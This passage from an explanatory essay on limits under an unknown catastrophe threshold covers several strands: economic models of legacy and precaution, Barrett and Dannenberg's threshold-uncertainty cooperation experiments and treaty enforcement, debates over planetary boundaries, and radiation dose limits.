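provided that Q<sub>E</sub> is below Q<sub>D</sub>. The formula also explains the earlier difference between 113 and 125. Suppose that the delay is short enough to ignore discounting, so k is 1, and that the loss is always 150, so L′ is zero. With no legacy, the limit is 113. With a legacy of 25% it is 125, the same as for people who choose the total once. They, too, have a 25% chance of being past the threshold without knowing it.

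### Going further or cutting back

Which of the two totals is larger depends mainly on whether people can still limit the damage after triggering a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié prove a theorem for each case.

When Q<sub>E</sub> is below Q<sub>D</sub>, cutting back does little to reduce the damage from a catastrophe. For people who start below both, the best policy never lowers the cumulative total and eventually holds it somewhere between Q<sub>E</sub> and Q<sub>D</sub>. The larger the legacy when people stop, the higher the final total. If a catastrophe is probably coming and they can't do much about it, they may as well enjoy the benefits until it happens. In the running example with a fixed loss, Q<sub>E</sub> is 113 and Q<sub>D</sub> is 200, so the more likely it is that people have crossed the threshold, the further above 113 they should go.

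When Q<sub>E</sub> is above Q<sub>D</sub>, a smaller total makes the catastrophe much less harmful. Suppose the loss is no longer fixed, but is 3 for every unit of the total above 50 when the catastrophe occurs. The loss at a total of 100 is still 150, but L′ is now 3, so Q<sub>E</sub> becomes 107 and Q<sub>D</sub> becomes 50. People who have just jumped to 130 should cut the total towards 50 while the danger is greatest. If the catastrophe does not occur, the legacy fades and they should slowly return to 130, but go no higher. A larger legacy justifies a deeper or longer cut, but the final total is still 130.

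The recommendation to return assumes that each quiet year is good evidence and that people can restore what they gave up. It is less convincing for a process as slow as ice sheet loss.

Liski and Salanié illustrate both cases with an epidemic in which too many infections could overwhelm the health system. A planner who prioritizes the economy lets infections rise, and accepts more of them when the legacy is higher. A planner who prioritizes saving lives and starts with many infections orders a complete lockdown, then relaxes it as the danger of a breakdown fades, and infections eventually return to their starting level.

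They suggest that such beliefs could explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, which resembles a belief in a large legacy. The explanation is possible, but the countries' choices don't test it, because different views about the burden of restrictions could have produced the same policies. And in the model, a large legacy leads to looser restrictions only if people can do little to reduce the damage.

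### A carbon budget of unknown size

The same reasoning applies to a carbon budget if the budget is an unknown threshold. Published budgets are different because they start from a temperature limit that governments chose. In Liski and Salanié's version, every tonne of emissions brings the same benefit. After a catastrophe occurs, every tonne emitted up to that point adds the same amount of harm.

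Suppose first that the benefit of a tonne exceeds this harm after allowing for delay, and that past emissions are below Q<sub>E</sub>. If the legacy is small, the best policy is to emit at the maximum rate until a certain date and then stop. A larger legacy justifies a later stopping date and a bigger budget. Above a critical legacy, the best policy sets no limit, and the planner keeps emitting until a catastrophe is certain.

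If the harm exceeds the benefit and past emissions are already above Q<sub>E</sub>, the best policy depends on how large those emissions are. If they are small, people should stop emitting at once and hold the total where it is. If they are larger, people should first remove carbon from the air, later emit again and finally stop at the original total. The budget is the same in both cases, but in the second people use part of it later.

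The discount rate can decide which policy is best. At a discount rate of 2%, removing carbon early makes sense only if the harm per tonne is more than twice the benefit when the average delay is 50 years, or more than 21 times the benefit when it is 1,000 years. For a threat as slow as the melting of Greenland, the calculation therefore favours continued emissions largely because it gives so little weight to people in the distant future, and someone who rejects that weighting has no reason to accept the conclusion.

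The argument for unlimited emissions also holds only if there is just one catastrophe to trigger. Scientists have identified many parts of the Earth system that could tip at different temperatures. Even if one ice sheet were probably already lost, that would be no reason to risk another or the Amazon forest. Liski and Salanié describe their climate examples as stylized. A third example, in which emissions also cause gradual damage, can fall into either case depending on the hazard. Before using the theorems to set a real carbon budget, analysts would have to estimate the legacy of past emissions.

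### Precaution without a record of the past

In these models, the planner knows the full history of the activity. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) study a succession of decision-makers who lack that knowledge, and use the results to explain why people might follow the precautionary principle.

In their model, a catastrophe can strike at any time, and it becomes more likely once the total passes an unknown tipping point. A catastrophe ends all further benefits. A planner who knew that the tipping point had passed would choose the activity level with the greatest immediate benefit, since holding back could no longer reduce the danger. Before a known tipping point, the planner holds back to delay reaching it, and holds back more as the point gets closer. For example, if the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to 5% at the tipping point and the discount rate is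 2%, activity just before the tipping point falls to about 65% of the unrestrained level.

When the tipping point is unknown, the best level of activity depends on the cumulative harm so far and the probability that it has already passed the tipping point. Guillouet and Martimort imagine a series of decision-makers who share the same goals, each in charge for only a moment. If each can see what the earlier ones did, they can work out this probability and follow the best policy.

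Now suppose that decision-makers see only the current total. One who considers raising activity knows that later decision-makers won't find out. They will see a higher total but assume that everyone before them followed the usual rule. The increase therefore won't make them as pessimistic as it should, or lead them to conclude that restraint has become pointless, so each decision-maker has less reason to increase activity. Everyone also expects past activity to have been low and therefore thinks that the tipping point probably still lies ahead, which is a reason to keep activity low.

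Guillouet and Martimort consider this caution excessive, because a planner with full information would choose more activity. They report that the welfare loss in their simulations was small and that the two policies differed mainly in the early years. This makes precaution look like a small mistake rather than the best policy. The caution also depends on special assumptions, such as that decision-makers can't tell how long the activity has been going on, and that each judges the future using successors' beliefs even after acting in a way that makes those beliefs wrong.

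More importantly, people in Guillouet and Martimort's model can't make the catastrophe less harmful by reducing the total beforehand. In Liski and Salanié's model, when such reductions help a lot, a large legacy is a reason to cut back. Hiding the past could then make people too bold, because they wouldn't know they needed to prepare. Guillouet and Martimort show how missing records can lead to caution, but not that they always will.

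### Missing odds and unlimited losses

These calculations need the odds of crossing and a finite figure for the loss, and a common objection is that nobody can supply either. The odds do affect the limit, as they did when limits were based on a 10% risk. With a loss of 150 and a total chosen once, the limit would be 180 if there were an 80% chance that the threshold lay between 180 and 200, with the other 20% spread evenly below 180. The limit would fall to 100 if the 80% lay between 100 and 120, with the other 20% spread evenly above 120.

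Lemoine and Traeger gave the planner in their model an extra dislike of poorly understood risks. Even an extreme dislike raised the 2015 carbon tax by only 6% and changed peak warming by less than 0.2°C. This suggests that the planner's attitude to ambiguity matters less than the odds it starts with. Those odds were equal for every temperature up to 4.27°C, and changing that upper limit had a larger effect on the tax.

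The average loss from crossing the threshold can be infinite. Suppose a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely. Losses of around 1,000 then add as much to the average as losses of around 100, and so do losses of around 10,000, so the average has no upper bound. Weighing that average against the benefit of more activity rules out any step that might cross the threshold. Analysts can avoid this result by setting a maximum loss, but their choice of maximum may then determine the limit.

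Society also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down in that case. Even if preventing each catastrophe would be worth the cost on its own, society should not necessarily prevent them all. A limit calculated for one threshold in isolation may therefore be wrong, even if it uses the right odds and the right loss.

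These objections affect some conclusions more than others. In the running example, people who want to stop at 100 need to show only that the loss is at least 200, while people who want to go to 125 have to defend a figure close to 150. Both arguments still rely on the odds of crossing, but an unlimited loss is a problem only for someone who wants to enter the zone of uncertainty.

The risk of misjudging the loss can also be a reason for caution. If people choose 125 because they think the loss is 150 and it turns out to be 300, they are about 31 worse off on average than if they had stopped at 100. If they stop at 100 because they think the loss is 300 and it turns out to be 150, they are only about 6 worse off on average than if they had chosen 125. This reason for caution disappears when the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 250, because either mistake then leaves them about 14 worse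 off.

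## Why an unknown threshold can make a shared limit fail

In the calculations so far, a single planner chose the limit and kept to it. When many parties share the total, each bears only part of the risk it adds. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg argue that groups can still stay below a threshold if they know where it is, but will usually exceed it if they don't.

In the running example, suppose ten users share the activity equally and each would lose 20 in a catastrophe, or 200 in total. With a loss that large, a single planner would stop at the safe total of 100. Each user gets a benefit of 4 − 0.2s from one more unit, where s is the amount that user already has. When all ten have the same amount, this equals the 4 − 0.02S used earlier.

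If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, each user can safely take 15 units. A user who went on to 20, where further units are worth nothing, would gain 2.5 and lose 20, so nobody does. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere from 100 to 200, another unit adds a 1 in 100 chance of losing 20, an average loss of only 0.2 for the user. Each user therefore continues until the value of another unit, 4 − 0.2s, falls to 0.2, which happens at 19 units. The total reaches 190, with a 90% chance of catastrophe, and the users end up with about 22 each on average instead of the 30 they would have had if the total had stopped at 100.

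Uncertainty thus gave the group a reason to stop at 100 instead of 150, but its members went to 190. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) finds the same reversal in a model of climate agreements. Not knowing the threshold can make countries want deeper emissions cuts but lead them to make smaller ones.

### How a known threshold deters free riders

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg turned the argument into a game for ten players. Each player has 20 poker chips and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. Each chip in the pool stands for one unit of harm avoided, so the pool has to reach a threshold instead of staying below one. If harm would total 300 without cuts, a pool of 200 chips lowers it to 100, the safe end of the running example, while a pool of 100 chips lowers it only to 200.

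Ten of each player's chips cost €0.10 each and represent ordinary cuts in emissions. The other ten cost €1 each and represent an expensive technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each player receives €0.05 for every chip in the pool, whoever contributed it, to reflect that lower emissions also reduce the gradual harm from warming. If the pool falls short of the threshold, every player loses €15.

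Without the threshold, this would be an ordinary prisoners' dilemma. Contributing a cheap chip costs its owner €0.10 and earns the group €0.50, but the owner gets only €0.05 of that. Contributing an expensive chip would cost its owner more than the whole group would gain.

A known threshold of 150 changes the players' incentives. Suppose each player contributes 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. If one player contributes nothing instead, that player saves €6 but gives up €0.75 in payments from the pool and loses €15 in the disaster. Withholding even one chip triggers the same €15 loss. The group needs no court or sanctions to enforce the limit, because anyone who breaks it suffers the disaster too.

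It is also stable for everyone to contribute nothing, because a single player with 20 chips can't reach 150 alone and has no reason to try. The players are therefore in a coordination game, and it is hard to settle on the better outcome without communicating. Barrett discusses an earlier experiment in which six players each had €40 and together had to contribute €120 or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. The players couldn't communicate, and only five of ten groups succeeded.

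Barrett shows that a treaty could have solved the problem in that game. If all six players sign, each contributes €20 and keeps €20. If one withdraws, the other five do best by contributing only €84 between them. The player who withdrew must then either add the missing €36 and keep €4, or contribute nothing and keep €4 on average. Staying in the treaty would have left that player with €20, so nobody withdraws.

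### The dividing line

Suppose instead that the threshold in the ten-player game is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. If all ten players contribute all their chips, the pool reaches 200 and everyone is safe. A player who keeps one expensive chip saves €1, gives up €0.05 from the pool and adds a 1 in 100 chance of losing €15, which costs €0.15 on average. On average, the player gains €0.80, while each of the other nine loses €0.20, or €1.80 in total.

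Each player has the same reason to keep every expensive chip. The cheap chips alone add up to 100, which is too few to lower the chance of disaster, so a player gains by keeping those too. The only stable outcome is that nobody contributes, even though everyone would be better off if all the players contributed all their chips.

The general rule needs five quantities. Let N be the number of players, X the loss to each in a disaster, c the cost of an expensive chip, b the payment each player receives for every chip in the pool, and W the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. One chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W. When the others are contributing enough to remove all risk, a player will do the same only if

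X / W ≥ c − b

The group as a whole counts everyone's losses and payments, so it wants another chip within the range if

N × X / W ≥ c − b × N

When X is 15, c is 1, b is 0.05, N is 10 and W is 100, contributing a chip saves the player an expected 0.15 at a net cost of 0.95, so the player keeps it. For the group as a whole, the expected saving is 1.5 and the net cost is 0.5, so the group does better on average if the player contributes the chip.

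Rearranging the player's condition gives the widest range under which full contributions are stable:

W ≤ X / (c − b) = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg derive this dividing line in their next paper. Players who trust one another have good reason to contribute if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, but each player does better by holding back if it is wider. The group's condition, however, holds for any width up to 300.

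The size of the disaster matters too. The table shows how large each player's loss would have to be in five versions of the game. The group's figures include the cost of the expensive chips needed just to reach the range.

| Where the threshold may lie | Loss per player that makes full safety worthwhile for the group | Loss per player that keeps each one contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €2.50 | €5.25 |
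| 145 to 155 | €2.75 | €9.50 |
| 140 to 160 | €3.00 | €19.00 |
| 135 to 165 | €3.25 | €28.50 |
| 100 to 200 | €5.00 | €95.00 |

From the first row to the last, the loss needed to justify full safety only doubles, but the loss needed to keep individuals contributing rises eighteenfold. A loss of €15 is enough in only the first two of the five rows.

A group would do better knowing that the threshold was 160 than knowing only that it was between 140 and 160. If it were known to be 160, a loss of €6.20 would be enough to keep each player contributing. Precise information about the threshold can therefore help a group cooperate, even when it is bad news.

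The number of players matters because it determines how much of the damage each one bears. If N players equally share the same total loss of €150 and the same total payment of €0.50 per chip, the dividing line is 150 / (N − 0.5). It is 100 for two players, who could just manage the range from 100 to 200. It falls to 15.8 for ten players and to less than one chip for 200. On this reasoning, a limit is much easier to sustain when a few large contributors share it than when many small ones do.

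Groups may find it harder to agree on a limit under real uncertainty than in the game. In the game, every threshold within a range is equally likely, so the risk falls steadily until it reaches zero at 200 chips. If a player then withholds one chip, the chance of disaster rises to 1%. Barrett points out that most probability distributions have no such cutoff. With a bell curve, each chip beyond the middle reduces the risk by less than the one before, so no total stands out for a group to agree on and defend. He finds that it makes little difference whether the distribution gives extreme thresholds a moderate or a very small probability.

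### Four hundred students and a spinning wheel

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the argument with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They formed 40 groups of ten and assigned ten groups to each of four versions of the game. In two versions the threshold was 150, and in the other two it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. They also varied the loss, which was either a known €15 or an unknown amount from €10 to €20.

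The students played for real money, and the instructions did not mention climate change. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these non-binding figures and then chose how much to contribute. Where the threshold or the loss was unknown, a volunteer spun a computerized wheel at the end to determine it.

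| Threshold | Loss | Average proposal for the pool | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 150.9 | Eight avoided disaster |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 155.5 | All ten avoided disaster |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77.2 | Disaster certain for nine, 93% likely for one |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 79.9 | Disaster certain for seven, 80 to 91% likely for three |

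When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster. The other two failed because one person in each contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and none of them avoided it.

Players who didn't know the threshold fell short of the best group total at every stage. That total, 200, would have removed all risk. Their average proposal in the version with a fixed loss would have left a 34% chance of disaster, and their pledges would have left 42%. Their actual contributions, about half of what they had pledged, made disaster certain in almost every group. *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) describes the same sequence among states. They may recognize the best target but propose a weaker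 one, pledge less than the weaker target requires, and then do less than they pledged.

The students' explanations fit the theory. When the threshold and loss were both known, 71% said they pledged mainly to signal what they would do or to build trust. When the threshold was unknown but the loss was known, 66% said they pledged mainly to get others to contribute. The share who did not trust the other players at all to keep their pledges rose from 2% to 41%.

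Misunderstanding the odds does not explain the collapse. Before the wheel was spun, players guessed on average that the threshold would be about 151, very close to the true mean of 150. About 60% of players gave risk-averse answers to a separate question, but they contributed no more than the others.

The theory predicted that groups facing an unknown threshold would contribute nothing, but they contributed almost 80 chips on average. In the version with a fixed loss, 30% of players gave nothing and 36% gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Many described giving ten as a compromise between their own interests and the group's.

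An uncertain threshold may do some good compared with having none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, report average contributions of only 49 chips in a version without a threshold. Fear of an uncertain disaster thus raised contributions by more than half, but not by enough to prevent the disaster, so the extra chips only reduced gradual harm.

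Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. This makes sense because a player who breaks a known limit still brings on the entire loss, whatever its size. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was almost twice the €5.25 needed to deter a player from contributing nothing, so the result does not show that groups would cooperate if the disaster might be trivial.

### Cooperation on either side of the line

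The 2012 experiment compared perfect knowledge of the threshold with a very wide range. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, also tested ranges in between. They kept the average threshold at 150 and the loss at €15, and compared ranges 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100 chips wide. The results cover 500 students, including 200 from the earlier experiment, who supplied the data for the 0-chip and 100-chip ranges.

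| Where the threshold may lie | Average total contributed | Lowest and highest group totals | Players who contributed at least what they pledged | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 98% | Eight avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 | 80% | Four removed all risk, six faced a 20 to 70% chance of disaster |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 | 55% | Disaster certain for all ten |
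| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 | 46% | Disaster certain for all ten |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 18% | Disaster certain for nine, 93% likely for one |

Average contributions were almost a quarter lower when the threshold range was 20 wide rather than 10, and no group with the wider range reached even the lowest possible threshold. The formula had put the dividing line between these widths, at 15.8.

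The groups with a range of 145 to 155 did well, even though ten people can't split 155 chips equally. To reach 155, some had to contribute 16 while others could contribute 15, and they had no rule for deciding who should give more. Most groups still fell slightly short of full safety, which shows that players can have the right incentives and still fail to coordinate perfectly.

Trust declined more gradually than the disaster figures suggest. The share of players who kept their pledges was already lower at a width of 10 than with a known threshold, and it kept falling well beyond the dividing line. Contributions also fell as the range widened from 20 to 100, although the theory predicts zero contributions at all three widths in that span. Players were most likely to feel strongly betrayed at a width of 20. Many of them had apparently still expected the group to succeed, whereas players with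 the widest range expected little from one another.

These results support the predicted location of the line for one set of payoffs, but they don't show that the line moves as the formula implies, because the loss, the costs and the number of players never changed. An experiment could test this by keeping the range at 140 to 160 and raising the loss from €15 to €25, which should make full contributions stable again. Later experiments with other designs have generally found the same contrast between known and uncertain thresholds, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

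If there is a dividing line, modest improvements in knowledge may do little to prevent disaster. If scientists narrowed the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20, the players would still fail. Most of the improvement in their chances of avoiding disaster would come from narrowing it further, from 20 to 10. For the same reason, an early-warning signal would help a group cooperate only if it located the threshold precisely enough and early enough to act.

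### From chips to climate talks

In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments recognized a limit of 2°C of warming but left each country to choose its own emission cuts. The resulting pledges made it almost certain that warming would exceed the limit. Barrett and Dannenberg liken this to their experiment, where players agreed that they should avoid disaster but then promised too little to do so.

The comparison with the climate talks is reasonable, but it can't confirm that uncertainty about the threshold caused countries to do too little. Countries would also have a reason to leave the work to others if warming caused only gradual damage, with no threshold, and the game predicts zero contributions in both cases.

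Barrett and Dannenberg argue that agreeing on a number is not enough. Governments can adopt 2°C or 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide as a limit, but a country that slightly exceeds its share does not set off a disaster by doing so. Only a real threshold at a known level creates that penalty. They suggest that this may be why negotiators wanted scientists, rather than politicians, to identify the danger point.

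The researchers apply the argument directly to the planetary boundary for carbon dioxide, which is 350 parts per million, the safe end of a range that runs to 550. In the game, countries could all agree that 350 was best and still let the concentration rise past 550. The limit of 350 could still be right, but a good case for a limit doesn't give each country enough reason to observe it. The researchers had not estimated the costs and losses of real countries, so they can't tell from the game how precisely scientists would have to locate the climate's threshold before cooperation became likely.

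Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would solve the problem. If it were certain to cause a catastrophe once carbon dioxide reached a stated concentration, every country would know the threshold. He mentions a milder attempt by the US Congress, which faced automatic tax rises and spending cuts at midnight on December 31, 2012, unless it passed a new law. People called this the "fiscal cliff". But the economy would not have fallen into recession at once, which weakened the threat and led some to prefer the term "fiscal slope".

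### Treaties that change the incentives

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend creating a penalty that does not depend on the threshold, such as restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty. Such a penalty can turn the two-country prisoners' dilemma from the start into a coordination game. In that dilemma, each country gets 1 if both cut emissions, but a country that lets the other cut alone gets 3. If a country that cuts also restricts trade with one that doesn't, and this lowers the outsider's payoff by 3, free riding brings 0, so each country prefers to cut if the other does. If neither cuts, neither restricts trade and both still get 0.

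The same approach would work in the game with chips. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone else contributes 20 chips, the most a player can gain is €8, by keeping all ten expensive chips. A penalty of more than €8 for contributing fewer than 20 chips would therefore remove the temptation. The group would need to know what each player contributed, but not where the threshold was. It would still have to decide how much safety to aim for.

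The main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments agreed on it within two years of the ozone hole's discovery in 1985, and it took effect in 1989. It banned members from trading many ozone-depleting substances and products with countries outside the treaty, so a company couldn't escape the rules by moving its factory to one of those countries and exporting to members. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, a country that expected others to join would lose more from the trade restrictions than it could gain by staying out.

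The Montreal Protocol's success doesn't clearly prove that trade restrictions work. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several other advantages it had. Companies had reasonable substitutes for the harmful gases, scientists agreed on the cause, and the public could easily understand the risk of skin cancer. For most countries, the expected benefits exceeded the costs, and some influential states had reason to act even alone. A country that gains by acting alone isn't in a prisoners' dilemma. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* notes some uncertainty about how much the treaty sped up the fall in emissions.

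Climate change is harder because almost every industry uses energy, and replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing a few gases. *Earth stewardship* describes William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get. Members might not impose this penalty, however, because restricting trade also hurts the country that does it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He suggested dividing the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

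Trade is nevertheless a promising source of leverage. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) argues that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation on the climate. A country can withdraw trade benefits from a partner that breaks a deal, but it can't exclude that partner from the benefits of a stable climate.

In a later paper, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) examine whether players would choose to link trade to contributions. They conclude that if players decide this independently and without commitment, the result is at best another coordination game, and players can't be relied on to reach the better outcome. A threat of trade restrictions may therefore be effective once enough countries have adopted it, but too few may do so.

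Public scrutiny is a gentler alternative. The Paris Agreement relies on it heavily, with countries choosing their own pledges and then reviewing one another's progress. In slides summarizing another experiment with Dannenberg, Barrett (2016) reports that this kind of review raised players' targets and pledges but not their contributions. He concludes that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for tasks that need only coordination.

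Adopting a technical standard can be such a task when the standard becomes more valuable to each country as others adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, the treaty that limits pollution from ships, which reduced the oil tankers released into the sea. Tanker owners want access to many ports, so the more countries require a standard, the less an owner gains from a ship that doesn't meet it. Officials can also inspect a ship in port more easily than they can measure what it discharges at sea.

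However, a standard controls equipment, not total harm. If the number of tankers doubled, total pollution could rise even if every ship complied. Barrett accepts that agreements on technical standards may fall short of the best possible outcome, whereas trade restrictions can in theory achieve it. To stay within a cumulative limit, countries would still have to add up the harm that occurred under the standard and tighten the standard whenever the total came too close to the limit.

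## Whether thresholds exist and can be detected in advance

The threat of disaster can keep a group within its limit only if the threshold is real. Some ecologists think many supposed thresholds don't exist, at least for the planet as a whole. Most climate scientists accept that ice sheets and ocean currents can tip, but they disagree about whether measurements can show when one is about to tip.

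### Boundaries without a global threshold

*The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist, 2012; the first author is Ted Nordhaus, not the economist William Nordhaus) is a review of the evidence for each planetary boundary, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank. It found no global threshold for six of the ten processes, counting nitrogen and phosphorus separately.

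| Process | Global threshold, according to Nordhaus and colleagues | Boundary in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Crossed |
| Ocean acidification | Yes | Crossed |
| Ozone layer | Partly | Not crossed |
| Phosphorus | Speculative | Crossed |
| Nitrogen | No | Crossed |
| Biodiversity | No | Crossed |
| Land use | No | Crossed |
| Freshwater | No | Crossed |
| Chemical pollution | No | Crossed |
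| Airborne particles | No | Not crossed |

For the six processes without a threshold, damage increases with the total but never suddenly becomes much worse. Nordhaus and colleagues therefore call any global boundary for them arbitrary, and add that most of the damage is local. Where farmers use too much nitrogen fertilizer, it pollutes groundwater and creates coastal dead zones, but in much of Africa more fertilizer would improve harvests. Using less in Africa would not clean the water elsewhere, so a global cap is little help to governments in either place.

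*Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, 2018) criticizes the biodiversity boundary. Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate would have been exceptional even when averaged over a decade, but Montoya and colleagues see no reason why losing those island species should cause a worldwide collapse. They also warn of moral hazard, because people who believe that some amount of damage is safe may feel free to do that much.

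Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen, three of the framework's main developers, replied when the critique appeared online, in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017). They said that they had never claimed biodiversity had a global tipping point, and that they assumed most of the nine processes had none. They included biodiversity because living things help regulate the climate and the water cycle, so damage to many ecosystems adds up. They also rejected the charge of moral hazard, arguing that extinctions were running at 10 to 100 times the boundary, so respecting it would take a major transformation. They added that people could become just as complacent after meeting the targets the critics favoured, such as protecting 17% of the land.

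The reply to the moral hazard objection is convincing, because that objection applies to any target. On thresholds, the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, quote Rockström's group comparing a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. That comparison works for climate change and ocean acidification. But nobody has found a global tipping point for biodiversity, land use, freshwater, nitrogen, chemicals or airborne particles, so anyone who proposes a boundary for one of these has to explain why it should be set at that level.

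Montoya and colleagues also complained that the newer biodiversity measures had no defined units. In *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) replied that the 2015 revision defined every control variable. But defining a measure's units doesn't establish what level of damage is dangerous.

A more recent attack, *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes* (Pimm, Davies and Gittleman, 2026), looked for signs of collapse in African wildlife. The human population of sub-Saharan Africa has grown three and a half times in 50 years, so Pimm and his colleagues expected any collapse to be obvious there. They used 1,623 series of animal counts from the Living Planet Index, the source of a widely quoted figure that monitored wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 73% in 50 years. About two-thirds of the series contained only two to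 four counts, and the shortest were very erratic. Populations counted at least seven times had, on average, grown or hardly changed. Of the 14 species with the best data, all mammals, only the black rhino had mostly declined, because of poaching.

This is good evidence that the counted populations have not collapsed, but weaker evidence about thresholds. Researchers usually count animals where some still live, so the record can omit places that have already lost their wildlife. Pimm and colleagues acknowledge that many of these species now occupy a fraction of their former range.

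The delay between damage and its visible effects makes the evidence even harder to interpret. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes an attempt to locate a biodiversity threshold that produced estimates from 30 to 90% of the original number of individuals remaining. Much of the world's land is already below 90%, yet most ecosystems still function. Either the damage has yet to appear or 90% is too strict, and the present data fit both explanations.

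### Looking for thresholds in field data

Individual ecosystems could have thresholds even if the planet's biodiversity as a whole does not. Rockström has called the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery "a very precise tipping point". Montoya and colleagues attribute the collapse to ordinary overfishing, noting that fleets had more than tripled their usual catch in the 1960s. The two explanations are compatible, because heavy fishing can push a stock below the level from which it readily recovers.

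In 2020, Montoya, Donohue and seven other ecologists searched much more widely. They collected meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and divided them into 36 datasets with 4,601 measured effects. The effects came from field experiments and observations of ecosystems under pressures such as warming, fertilizer and fishing. Each study compared an ecosystem under pressure with one that was not, so the team could see how the effect changed as the pressure grew. They applied three tests to each dataset.

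| Test | What a threshold should produce | Datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response change as the pressure grows? | A change, though gradual damage would also produce one | 23 of 36 |
| Does the spread of responses change? | A wider spread once some ecosystems have tipped | 8 of 36 |
| Do the responses form separate groups? | One group that has tipped and one that has not | 0 of 36 |

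Even among the eight datasets with a changing spread, only three fitted the idea that a new kind of response appears above some level of pressure. Those three covered the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals and fertilizer on microbes. The team also found that small pressures sometimes had large effects, and warned that people who expect a threshold will underestimate these effects. They concluded that researchers would probably never be able to derive safe operating spaces from such data.

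The team acknowledged that thresholds could still exist. If 100 lakes each tip at a different level of pollution, spread evenly from 100 to 200, then 30 have tipped when pollution reaches 130, and 60 when it reaches 160. The average condition of the lakes worsens at a constant rate, although each lake changes abruptly. The lakes would still form two groups, clear and murky, but natural differences between them could blur the groups together. When the ecologists tried their tests on simulated data with known thresholds, the test for separate groups failed once they added moderate random variation.

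In 2021, four scientists, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied that there was extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems and that pooling many cases could hide them. Sediment records support this view. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long ecological records, reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganized in response to outside pressure, over much longer periods than most experiments cover. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes the dispute partly to researchers working at different scales, in different ecosystems and with different methods.

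A manager who has seen similar lakes turn murky has good reason to allow for a threshold, but a government that sets one limit for thousands of different ecosystems should expect the damage to build up more gradually. The four scientists argue that such a limit can still be useful if it is based on how much damage people find acceptable.

### A limit when every dose does harm

Radiation safety already works this way. Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose of radiation adds to a person's risk of cancer in proportion to its size:

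added risk = k × dose

The International Commission on Radiological Protection estimates k for fatal cancer at roughly 5 in 10,000 per rem, the US unit of dose. US rules allow workers up to 5 rem a year and members of the public up to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed facility. At that value of k, a worker who received 5 rem every year would add a quarter of a percentage point to their risk of dying from cancer each year, or about 10 points over 40 years. A member of the public who received 0.1 rem would add 1 in 20,000 to their risk.

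Neither limit marks a point at which harm begins. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* explains that the commission chose the worker limit in 1991 to make the risk of fatal cancer from radiation at work about the same as the risk of dying on the job in other industries. The worker limit therefore reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

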